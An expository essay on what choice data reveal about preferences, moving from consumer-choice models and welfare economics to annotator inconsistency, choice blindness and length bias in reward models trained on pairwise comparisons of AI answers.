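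Kohli and Jedidi (2015) prove in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* that the logit model is a special case of elimination by aspects in which every option has one aspect of its own. Suppose a reader gives correctness a weight of 4, sources 2 and brevity 1, and compares answers that each have only one of these strengths. The correct answer beats the one with sources 4/(4 + 2) = 67% of the time, and the one with sources beats the short one 2/(2 + 1) = 67% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with scores of ln 4, ln 2 and ln 1 reproduces every share exactly. But the reader never weighs correctness against sources. They follow whichever aspect comes up first, which in the first comparison is correctness 67% of the time. The correct answer would always beat an answer with none of these strengths, but a logit model that gave that answer any finite score would predict some losses.

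Other menus expose the failure more plainly. Suppose a reader wants at least three correct facts and at most 300 words, and picks the best of whatever passes. The two menus below contain the same levels of each attribute in different combinations:

| Menu | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Reader picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and brevity go together | 1 fact, 500 words | 3 facts, 300 words | 5 facts, 100 words | Third |
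| More facts take more words | 1 fact, 100 words | 3 facts, 300 words | 5 facts, 500 words | Second |

Any linear model that rewards facts and penalizes length correctly predicts the choice from the first menu, because the third answer is best on both. In the second menu, each step down the list adds two facts and 200 words, so a linear model changes the score by the same amount each time. If that change is positive, the longest answer scores highest. If it is negative, the shortest does, and if it is zero, all three tie. No linear model can therefore predict that the reader will choose the middle answer. An analyst who saw this choice might well attribute it to the compromise effect, although the reader would choose the same answer if it were at the end of the list.

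In the second menu the attributes are negatively correlated, so options that are good on one tend to be bad on the other. Eric Johnson, Robert Meyer and Sanjoy Ghose argued in *When Choice Models Fail* (1989) that compensatory models describe noncompensatory choosers poorly in these conditions. When the attributes are uncorrelated or positively correlated, some option is often good on several of them, and very different decision rules select it. Researchers usually design their surveys so that attributes are uncorrelated. In markets they tend to be negatively correlated, because products that are worse on everything tend to disappear, leaving mostly products that are better on one attribute and worse on another.

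People may adapt, though. *Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) predicted that as attributes become more negatively correlated, people will rely more on strategies that use most of the information and make trade-offs. If so, linear models would do somewhat better on such menus than a simulation with fixed rules suggests. The weights would still not carry over between the two kinds of menu, because people would use different rules in each.

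### How many people screen

An analyst can also build the cutoffs into the model, as Gilbride and Allenby (2004) did for camera choices in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*. In their model, a person never chooses an option that fails their screen, and trades off attributes as usual among the options that pass. They estimated that 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute. According to Yee and colleagues, 58% screened on one attribute, 33% on two and 2% on three, while 8% made trade-offs throughout.

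The 92% is also estimated from choices, so it has some of the same ambiguity. If a study offers no enormous discounts, it can't distinguish a person who would accept a camera without a certain feature for an enormous discount from one who never would. Most of the 92% also seem to have made some trade-offs, ruling out some cameras on one feature and then weighing up the rest. A follow-up, *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, found that a model of this mixed kind described a commercial data set better than pure elimination by aspects did. For people who choose this way, weights may be meaningful only among the options that pass the screening.

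Yee and colleagues tested lexicographic rules on 339 students, who either ranked smartphones or chose the ones they would consider and ranked only those. A program searched for the order of features that best matched each student's ranking. The students later ranked two new sets of four phones. The lexicographic model predicted their first choice 60% of the time, compared with 55% for a standard logit model. The two models were about equally accurate at predicting which of two phones a student would rank higher.

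The logit model could adopt lexicographic weights, so Yee and colleagues also tried a version in which no feature could count more than four times as much as another. The lexicographic model predicted the order of pairs better than this version for 56% of students and worse for 43%. This fairly even split is much stronger evidence that people use different rules than that everyone uses either one. *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich, 2009) reports that the compensatory model predicted better overall, but that lexicographic rules predicted better for a considerable minority of people.

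### "As if" they traded off

Defenders of linear models can accept all of this, because they only need people to choose as if they added up weights, not to do so in their heads. Yee and colleagues, who don't advocate the linear model, say that it often gives an excellent approximation in this sense. They make no stronger claim for their own rules, saying only that respondents ranked phones as if they were following one or the other.

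Averaging over people makes the defense stronger. Suppose 100 readers each reject any answer longer than their own cutoff, and the cutoffs are spread evenly between 100 and 500 words. As an answer grows from 100 to 500 words, it loses about 25 readers for every 100 words added. A developer can use a straight line to predict how many readers a longer answer will lose, without needing to know that none of them is making a trade-off.

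The defense justifies using the weights only to predict choices among options like those in the data, with the same attribute ranges and similar correlations between attributes.

The problem is clearest when inferred weights are used to calculate compensation. Yee and colleagues give the example of a respondent who will consider only flip phones on the Verizon network. Suppose a linear model gives Verizon a weight of 3 and each dollar off the price a weight of 0.02. The model then implies that this person would pay $150 more for a phone on Verizon than for the same phone on another network. A rival network that relied on this figure and cut its price by $150 would expect half of such customers to switch, but none would switch at any price. The model would still fit the original choices very well if they never included a rival phone cheap enough to test it.

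Extending an attribute's range causes a similar problem. The weights 4-2-1 and 100-10-1 predict the same choice for every pair in the original example because an answer either cites sources or doesn't. Suppose the developer starts to vary the number of sources, and the analyst applies the weight to each source. The first model then predicts that three sources will make up for an incorrect answer, since 3 × 2 is more than 4. The second predicts that it will take eleven. A lexicographic reader would choose the correct answer no matter how many sources the incorrect one cited.

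Even within the original range, a single weight can misdescribe someone with a cutoff. Suppose a reader avoids answers of over 300 words but otherwise doesn't care about length. They choose a 200-word answer over a 400-word one 95% of the time, and split evenly between 100 and 200 words. A logit model fitted to equal numbers of both comparisons gives each 100-word reduction a weight of 0.86, so it predicts that the reader will choose the 100-word answer over the 200-word one 70% of the time. If a correct fact has a weight of 1, the developer would think it worth dropping a fact to shorten an answer by 120 words, even if the answer was already short enough. *Case Study 4*, a chapter on product surveys, warns of the same danger when people don't buy because they find a brand or feature unacceptable. It says that estimates that ignore this "will be too extreme and biased."

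A more flexible model that gives each range of lengths its own weight can partly fix this, because it will show the cutoff at 300 words. But this only works for cutoffs within the range of the data, and the model still assumes that a large enough gain elsewhere would make the reader accept a length that fails the cutoff.

### What a weight near zero can mean

A weight near zero can also result from a noncompensatory rule. The reader who looks at correctness first and sources second picks the answer with sources 95% of the time when two answers are equally correct. But if only 1% of the pairs tie on correctness, the fitted weight for sources is 0.09, and an analyst would probably report that the reader doesn't care about sources.

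An attribute can get a weight near zero because the rule never reached it, because the person didn't see it (one form of attribute non-attendance), or because they saw it and didn't value it. More data of the same kind won't separate these explanations, but two further comparisons can: one between answers that differ only in their sources, and another in which the analyst also makes that difference impossible to miss.

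| Why the weight is near zero | Answers differ only in sources | Same pair, with the sources pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| The reader didn't see the sources | Even split | Prefers the answer with sources |
| The rule never reached them | Prefers the answer with sources | Prefers the answer with sources |
| The reader doesn't value them | Even split | Even split |

Neither comparison is foolproof. A reader who finds two answers otherwise equal may look for a difference and notice sources they would normally have missed. Pointing out the sources may also suggest to readers that they ought to care about them. And a preference between otherwise equal answers shows that the attribute has some value but not how much, because even a trivial attribute can break a tie. To find out how much sources matter, the analyst has to make the reader give up something else to get them, for instance by offering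 an answer with sources against one that is shorter or has one more correct fact. The analyst can then vary the size of that advantage to see whether the reader ever switches.

Records of what people looked at, such as clicks or eye movements, are useful but can't alone show whether a reader values sources. A reader who stops once correctness decides the choice won't look at the sources, and neither will a reader who doesn't know they are there. A pair tied on correctness is more informative, because the first reader will then go on to the sources. If a reader checks both answers for sources, sees that only one has any, and still chooses the sourced answer only about half the time over many such pairs, the analyst has good grounds to conclude that the reader doesn't value sources.

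## Whether a choice expresses a stable preference or a value

People can notice every option, weigh every attribute and choose consistently, and still insist that their choices don't reflect what they want. Take a smoker who wants to quit. They know the price and the health risks, but on 88 evenings out of 100 they buy a pack and smoke after dinner. A logit model fitted to these choices puts smoking 2 units of scaled utility above going without, and it may well predict next month's choices accurately.

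The smoker's choice is the act of smoking. A preference is a ranking of the options, though people disagree about whether the ranking must exist in the smoker's mind or can exist only in the analyst's summary of the choices. The smoker values what they judge worth having or caring about, such as living to see their grandchildren grow up. Welfare is how well the smoker's life goes, which can depend on things they don't know about, such as an undetected tumor.

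An analyst who reads choice-derived weights as values infers people's preferences from their choices, and then their values from their preferences. Standard welfare economics goes further by assuming, as Dalton and Ghosal describe it, that the preferences people reveal in their choices are identical to the ones that represent their best interests. A smoker who wants to quit would disagree with at least part of this reasoning.

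### Preference as a summary of choice

Inferring a preference from choices is safest if a preference is just a pattern in those choices. Paul Samuelson, who founded this approach in 1938, wanted a theory of demand that made no claims about the mind. A shopper who buys A when they could have afforded B reveals a preference for A over B. To be consistent, they must not buy B on another occasion when they could have afforded A. If the choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe them with a utility function without knowing what the shopper was thinking.

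Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) forcefully defended this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argued that economic data show only what people chose in particular situations, and that no physiological examination can measure a person's risk aversion. In their view, if a new economic theory inspired by psychology predicts different choices, economists can test it on choices. If it doesn't, the psychological evidence has added nothing that economics needs.

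This view can account for a smoker who wants to quit. In earlier work on temptation, Gul and Pesendorfer treated the choice of a menu, the set of options available later, as a choice like any other. Someone who pays to keep cigarettes out of the house has chosen a menu without cigarettes over one with them, which a person who simply liked smoking would not do. The wish to quit therefore shows up in behavior, and an economist can model it without asking the smoker about it.

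On this view, weights inferred from choices only summarize those choices, so they can't misstate a preference, although they can fail to predict choices. The reader in the earlier example says that facts matter far more than brevity, but their choices trade a fact for 200 words. The weights contradict the reader only if the reader was describing which answers they pick. Cash and Oppenheimer's participants did this when they described their own decisions. But people who answer a survey about what matters to them are describing something else, and a summary of their choices can't show that their answers are wrong.

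### Beliefs and commitments

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman treat a preference as a state of mind that combines with others, most clearly beliefs, to produce a choice. Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her.

Beliefs affect attribute weights in the same way. Suppose a reader gives each correct fact a weight of 2 and doesn't care about citations for their own sake, but believes that a citation makes a claim 30 percentage points more likely to be correct. Adding a citation to one claim raises an answer's score by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the reader chooses that answer over an otherwise identical one 65% of the time. An analyst would report a weight of 0.6 on citations. If the reader learned that the AI system invents its citations, that weight would fall to zero, even though the reader's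 values had not changed.

Sen's best-known objection, in *Rational Fools* (1977), is that people sometimes choose an option they expect to be worse for themselves because they think they ought to. He calls this commitment. An annotator who enjoyed a rude joke may pick the polite answer because the guidelines call for harmless ones. The weight on politeness then reflects the annotator's sense of duty to the employer. It may predict the annotator's work perfectly but be poor evidence of what they would like from their own AI assistant.

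Hausman accepts that choices can be informative. He defines a preference as a ranking based on everything the person thinks relevant to how much they value the options, in a 2012 book that *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses at length. He considers preferences in this sense good evidence about welfare when people are well informed, thinking about their own interests and reasoning without distortion. He counts addiction and weakness of will among the distortions, so the smoker's evening choices fail his test.

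Analysts can test whether a choice depends on a belief by changing the belief. If readers still favor answers with citations after learning that the citations are fake, they must like something else about those answers. Commitments are harder to separate from values, because many people value doing what they think they ought to do.

### Looking for a preference behind the errors

Many economists accept that choices contain errors and try to infer the underlying preferences. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears and colleagues distinguished the preferences that best explain someone's choices from those that represent the person's actual interests. They expected the two to differ most when people passively accept a default, when the options are complex, when people have little experience, when sellers' marketing influences them, and when costs and benefits fall at different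 times, as when a smoker enjoys a cigarette decades before the harm appears. An annotator judging a long answer on an unfamiliar subject faces two of these conditions, complexity and inexperience.

One of their suggestions is to look at what people choose after plenty of practice. This makes sense for a pension plan or a new kind of software. It works less well for smoking, since someone who has smoked for 20 years is probably more addicted than a beginner.

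B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) wanted to assume less about what people really prefer. According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel separate the objects people choose between from the conditions in which they choose, such as the time of day or the wording of a question. If someone chooses A over B in all conditions, A counts as better for them, but if the choice changes with the conditions, the method doesn't rank the two.

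Suppose a reader would accept up to 200 extra words for one more fact when rested, but only 50 when hurried.

| Extra words that come with one more fact | Rested | Hurried | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Accepts | Accepts | The longer answer is better |
| 100 | Accepts | Rejects | None |
| 300 | Rejects | Rejects | The shorter answer is better |

Instead of a single trade-off ratio, the analyst gets a range from 50 to 200 words. Such a range can be wide. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money put a median value of $3.12 on the mug, while students who had been given the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. For a person with both valuations, Bernheim and Rangel's method would not rank the mug against any amount of money in between.

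To narrow the range, Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard choices that people made when they couldn't pay attention, process information properly or carry out what they wanted to do. Discarding the choices the smoker makes during a craving would leave the ones in favor of quitting. But deciding what to discard requires evidence from outside the choices, and sometimes a judgment about values. The hurried reader may have missed the extra fact, which would be a reason to discard the choice. Or they may have noticed it but had a better use for their time than reading another 100 words, in which case the choice was sensible.

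Economists haven't agreed on how to make such decisions. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a paper on how to assess welfare when choices are inconsistent, describes the literature as a "hodgepodge of approaches". Some researchers classify particular choices as mistakes, others try to respect choices as far as possible, and others ask people how happy they are.

### Whether an error-free preference exists

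Infante and colleagues doubt that removing the errors from a person's choices would always leave a preference behind. They think much of behavioral economics models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists have explained the faults in detail, but not how the inner agent arrives at its consistent preferences.

Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then suppose that Joe has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control, and call this version of him SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but he cannot calculate how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If his reasons don't determine which to choose, he makes no error by following his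 inclination toward whatever is at the front. His choices may then depend on the layout of the counter just as Joe's do.

In 2013, Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a model in which each consumer has constant attribute weights but gives too much weight to whichever attribute stands out among the options. With enough data on a consumer's choices, an analyst can reverse this distortion and recover the constant weights. The calculation is correct if the model is, but a good fit doesn't show that those weights exist in the consumer's mind. They could just be the numbers that make the model consistent with the choices.

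The smoker provides stronger evidence of an underlying preference than Joe does. People who throw away their cigarettes every morning and pay for nicotine patches are trying to overcome their own desire to smoke. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with an impulsive system and a far-sighted system may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. But they reject using the same model for everyday inconsistencies, where people show no sign of struggling against themselves.

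They also accept that choices can be mistakes when there is an outside standard to judge them by, as when customers pay more than they need to for identical electricity. By the same reasoning, an analyst can correct for a reader choosing a false statement because they thought it was true. But there is no outside standard for how many extra words a fact is worth to a reader, so an analyst needs some other justification for adjusting that ratio.

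### Why behavior can't separate goals from biases

Could an analyst who had seen enough of the smoker's behavior work out which choices were errors? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behavior would be enough. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns the goals into actions and contains all the person's biases. The observed behavior π is the result of applying one to the other:

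p(R) = π

They make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function fits the behavior when combined with a suitable planner. All four of these accounts fit the smoker:

| What the smoker wants | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they do, including the failed attempts to quit | Always picks what they want most |
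| To quit | Often gives in to cravings |
| The opposite of everything they do | Always picks what they want least |
| Nothing | Acts from fixed habits |

The logit model faces a version of the problem raised by the third account. A reader with λ = 1 and a taste weight of 1 on facts makes the same choices as a reader with λ = −1 and a weight of −1, because the product of λ and the weight is 1 for both. The second reader dislikes facts and is more likely to pick whichever answer they like less. Analysts rule out the second reader by assuming that λ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer, but they can't learn this from the choices.

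Scientists often deal with such problems by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and the first, third and fourth accounts need hardly anything more. For the fourth, the program stores the behavior and adds a planner that ignores goals. A realistic account must also specify how strong the cravings are, when they occur and how much they distort each decision, so its program is probably longer.

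Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd accounts are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that realistic accounts are longer. We also can't use simplicity to choose between a realistic account and its mirror image, because reversing both the goals and the planner makes the account barely longer.

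*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, contrasts preferences with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for making them. The accounts of the smoker all predict the same behavior, but a friend who wanted to help would hide the cigarettes if one account were true and buy more if another were.

Additional assumptions can narrow the possible explanations. Suppose the smoker gets 3 units of pleasure from a cigarette and 5 units of harm later, and counts everything in the future at half its value. In the evening, smoking is worth 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, so they smoke. The day before, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so smoking is worth 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1 and they plan not to. An analyst who assumes that the pleasure and harm don't change overnight can infer from the change of plan that the smoker gives extra weight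 to the present. Without that assumption, the change of plan fits equally well with a smoker who doesn't discount the future at all but values the pleasure at 4 the day before and at 5.5 in the evening.

Even an accurate estimate of the extra weight the smoker puts on the present doesn't show that this weight is a bias. To call it a bias, the analyst has to assume that the smoker's view from a day away represents their goals better than their view in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a rational action. The smoker's statement that they want to quit is useful evidence, but using it also requires assuming that people who say such things calmly and sincerely are usually describing their goals.

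The result leaves open the possibility that goals can be known. People judge one another's goals and weaknesses all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share many normative assumptions. Most people would immediately dismiss two or three of the four accounts, but they would be relying on what they already believe about human beings. An analyst who treats choice-derived weights as values relies on such beliefs too.

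### Weights that change with the question

If people had stable trade-offs, different ways of asking about them should give the same answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this in 1971 using pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Students chose between the bets in each pair and later put a price on each bet separately.

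Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. Of 173 students in the first experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. An analyst would infer from their choices that the chance of winning mattered most, but from their prices that the size of the prize mattered most. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect by using real payments and ruling out other explanations, but it persisted.

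Preference reversals may come from errors in the prices people set rather than in their choices. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later attributed most reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet, perhaps because setting a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. If that is right, choices are a better guide than prices to how people compare the two bets.

An experiment by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) poses a bigger problem for choice-derived weights. They asked people about two road safety programs in a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would reduce deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the program that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programs with one figure missing and had to fill it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers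 implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

The more expensive program saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Two thirds of the people who chose were therefore willing to pay at least that much per life, but nearly everyone who filled in a figure implied a lower value. Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect. People give more weight to the attribute they consider more important, here lives, when they choose than when they match. The researchers suggested that people who have to choose look for a simple reason, such as "it saves more lives". Matching requires people to work out an exchange rate, which gives the money more influence.

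Neither choosing between options nor filling in a figure is obviously the right way to measure how much people value lives. People who fill in a figure may anchor on the numbers in front of them instead of thinking about what a life is worth. People who choose may ignore the cost because the choice is hard and they want to be able to defend it. An analyst who takes the choices as the truth would conclude that people undervalue lives when they fill in a figure, but the same data would show that people overvalue lives when they choose if the figures were taken as the truth instead.

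Psychologists call a preference constructed if people form it while answering a question and are influenced by how it is asked. A constructed preference needn't be arbitrary. If one program saved more lives and cost less, nearly everyone would favor it however the question was asked. The way the question is asked matters most when people have to give up one good thing for another, which is when a trade-off ratio is supposed to be informative. A person can care consistently about both human life and public money without having a stable exchange rate between them.

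### Unstable judgments of AI answers

The same issue came up early in the training of language models. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had some people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and others choose between the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The choices disagreed with the order implied by the ratings for 59% of 500 pairs.

Most of these disagreements were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner (about 45% of pairs). The two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner. Different annotators did the two tasks, so some of the contradictions must come from differences between people. This makes the finding weaker evidence of constructed preferences than Lichtenstein and Slovic's, in which the same students contradicted themselves.

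The feedback method still affected which AI system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the rating-trained model. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model.

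Forced choices can also hide the absence of a preference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that annotators usually can't say that two answers are incomparable. If they have to pick one, they may pick differently on another day, which a system that learns from their choices may treat as irrational. Suppose a reader splits evenly between a kind answer and a precise one. If the reader finds them equally good, adding a correct fact to the precise answer should make the reader choose it more often, 73% of the time if a fact has a weight of 1. If the reader can't compare kindness with precision, the split may stay close to even, and an analyst would wrongly infer that the extra fact didn't matter to the reader.

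Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether annotators have a preference at all before deciding how to combine their answers. They distinguish genuine preferences from constructed ones, from errors caused by the task, and from non-attitudes, which are answers people give when they have no opinion but have to say something. In PRISM, a data set of ratings of AI answers, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

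Such examples are not typical. When annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. The greeting's differing ratings may also have a less troubling explanation. PRISM's participants could see replies from several AI systems at once, so the same greeting may have looked good next to one set and poor next to another.

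Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Developers who keep every annotator, assuming that inconsistency is random noise that averages out, would therefore get different verdicts from developers who remove the inconsistent ones.

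The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily closer to what people value. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favor people who see harm in nearly everything. People who find many prompts borderline may give more variable ratings because they are weighing real considerations on both sides. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such variation can be informative, since someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it. They also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

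### Missing a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of the comparisons, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Psychologists had already found that people often miss such swaps, even with photographs of faces, and call this choice blindness. Wu's participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

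One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet. People who can defend either answer may still have had a real reason for choosing the first.

But the participants saw both answers when they chose and only one when they explained their choice. To notice the swap, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and then trust their memory over the website. A reader who picks the answer with an extra fact 88% of the time could miss every swap, and a weight of 2 on facts would still accurately describe how they choose.

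The explanations also suggest that some people remembered more than they reported. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people gave reasons that matched their original answer, though they didn't object to the swapped answer on the screen. In 21%, the reasons matched the swapped answer, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match either. Only the 21% look like clear cases of people making up reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and those people may have had different reasons when they originally chose.

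Showing people the same pairs again some weeks later would better test whether their original choices had any basis. If they chose at random the second time, the first choice probably expressed nothing stable. Wu lists this test as future work. The evidence that swaps can create preferences is stronger. In earlier research on faces that Wu cites, swaps that people had accepted influenced their later choices. This shows that a preference can change easily, but not that there was none before the swap.

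In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on data in which some labels had been reversed at random. The missed swaps wouldn't have corrupted any labels, since they happened after people had chosen. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy at predicting which answer people had preferred. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, and halved when about 16% of labels were reversed. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

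Labeling errors can distort the weights in a logit model without lowering its accuracy. Suppose one more fact has a weight of 2 and 100 fewer words has a weight of 1, so that people pick the answer with the extra fact 88% of the time and the shorter answer 73% of the time. Reversing 10% of the labels lowers these shares to 80% and 68%, and the fitted weights fall to 1.42 and 0.78. The model still ranks the better answer first in both comparisons, so its accuracy on correctly labeled pairs is unchanged. But the weights have shrunk by different proportions, 29% and 22%, so one fact now seems to make up for 182 extra words instead of 200.

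## What reward models trained on pairwise comparisons recover

Nobody can compare every pair of answers an AI system might write, so developers fit a reward model to the comparisons they have and use it to score other answers. They then train the system to write answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned to favor long answers, the system will probably write longer ones, whether or not annotators wanted them.

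### How a reward model gets its weights

Each comparison in the training data consists of a prompt, the answer the annotator chose and the answer the annotator rejected. The training program scores both answers and calculates a loss, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as

loss = ln(1 + exp(−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]))

where r is the score. This is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice. If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7, the model gives that choice a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to widen the gap. The size of the push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, here 38%, so a surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one. Repeated over all the comparisons,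 this is the same maximum likelihood method that gave the weight for a correct fact, only with far more parameters.

A reward model can have an implicit weight on length even though it has no coefficient for it. If adding 100 words to an answer typically raises its score by 0.3, the implicit weight on 100 words is 0.3. Researchers can estimate such weights by editing answers and scoring them again, or by measuring features of many answers and regressing the scores on those features. They can also regress the annotators' judgments on the features, which shows what a model trained on those judgments is likely to pick up.

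A reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, so training can't improve the fit for one comparison without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, an answer that every annotator preferred can score lower than its rival. This happens when the weights that best fit all the comparisons together favor the rival.

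### When length stands in for accuracy

Suppose raters care only about accuracy. They pick the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time and are indifferent to length. In 70% of the pairs, the longer answer is also the more accurate one, perhaps because the system writes more when it knows the subject well. Raters therefore pick the longer answer in

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%

of pairs. An analyst who records only which answer is longer will give length a weight of ln(66/34), or about 0.66, although no rater cares about it.

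If the analyst also records which answer is more accurate, the weight on length drops to zero. Raters pick the longer answer 90% of the time when it is more accurate and 10% of the time when it is less accurate. The log-odds are 2.20 and −2.20, and only a weight of 2.20 on accuracy and 0 on length fits both values.

A rough measure of accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the analyst relies on a fact-checker who identifies the more accurate answer in 80% of pairs. Raters pick the longer answer 82% of the time when the fact-checker favors it, and 39% when the fact-checker favors the shorter one. Length keeps most of its weight because it still helps predict the choices where the fact-checker was wrong.

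| What the analyst records | Weight on length | Weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.66 | – |
| Length and the fact-checker's verdict | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Length and true accuracy | 0 | 2.20 |

A reward model is in much the same position as the analyst with the fact-checker. It is built on a language model that has learned many facts, so it can recognize some false claims but not all. Where it can't, a positive weight on length improves its predictions of which answer raters chose.

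A reward model's errors become a problem when a developer trains a system to get high scores from it. Suppose the reward model can't detect accuracy and scores the longer of two answers 0.66 higher. In the idealized version of training that Halpern and colleagues describe, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(strength × score), where the developer sets the strength. At a strength of 5, training multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by about 27.

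The system can now lengthen its answers without making them more accurate. Raters comparing a padded answer with an equally accurate short one will split evenly, although the reward model predicts that 66% will pick the padded one. If padding adds mistakes that make the longer answer less accurate in 70% of pairs, only 34% will pick the longer answer. Fitting length alone to these new comparisons would give a weight of −0.66, even though the raters and their values are the same.

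### What people rewarded in the PRISM data

Real data rarely include a record of true accuracy, and the choice of measures can determine what an analyst concludes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) demonstrated this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using the PRISM ratings of AI answers. They analyzed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses from 21 language models in late 2023.

PRISM's participants first rated how important attributes such as safety, factuality and creativity were to them, from 0 to 100. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same message from the same person, adjusting for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. They measured 12 features of the text, including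 seven meant to match attributes in the survey and five, such as length, that the survey hadn't asked about.

| Feature | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Caution markers (phrases expressing caution or caveats) | 0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100, yet caution markers, the intended measure of safety, had almost no effect on ratings. The markers may not capture safety well, so this result does not establish that people say they want safety but actually reward length.

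But caution markers were a poor measure of safety. After each conversation, participants rated the response they had liked best on each attribute, and they did not rate responses with more caution markers as safer. They did rate longer responses as more factual and informative, so part of length's 5.56 points may reflect its use as a sign of factuality, as in the worked example. The data can't show whether the longer responses were more factual, because nobody independently checked them.

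Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave an attribute more importance also rewarded it more. When they measured the attributes from the text, the reward for an attribute rose by an average of 0.00 rating points for each standard deviation of extra importance. When they instead measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response, the reward rose by an average of 0.85 points. So people who cared more about safety than about other attributes tended to favor models that others found safe, even if they didn't favor responses with more caution markers. The relationship disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, so general quality doesn't explain it.

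The comparison isn't entirely even, because perceptions averaged over many people are more reliable than a count of phrases in one response. The perceived attributes also overlap heavily, since models that people found factual usually struck them as helpful too. But an analyst with only the text measures would have concluded that the participants didn't know their own priorities, when the measures could have caused much of the mismatch.

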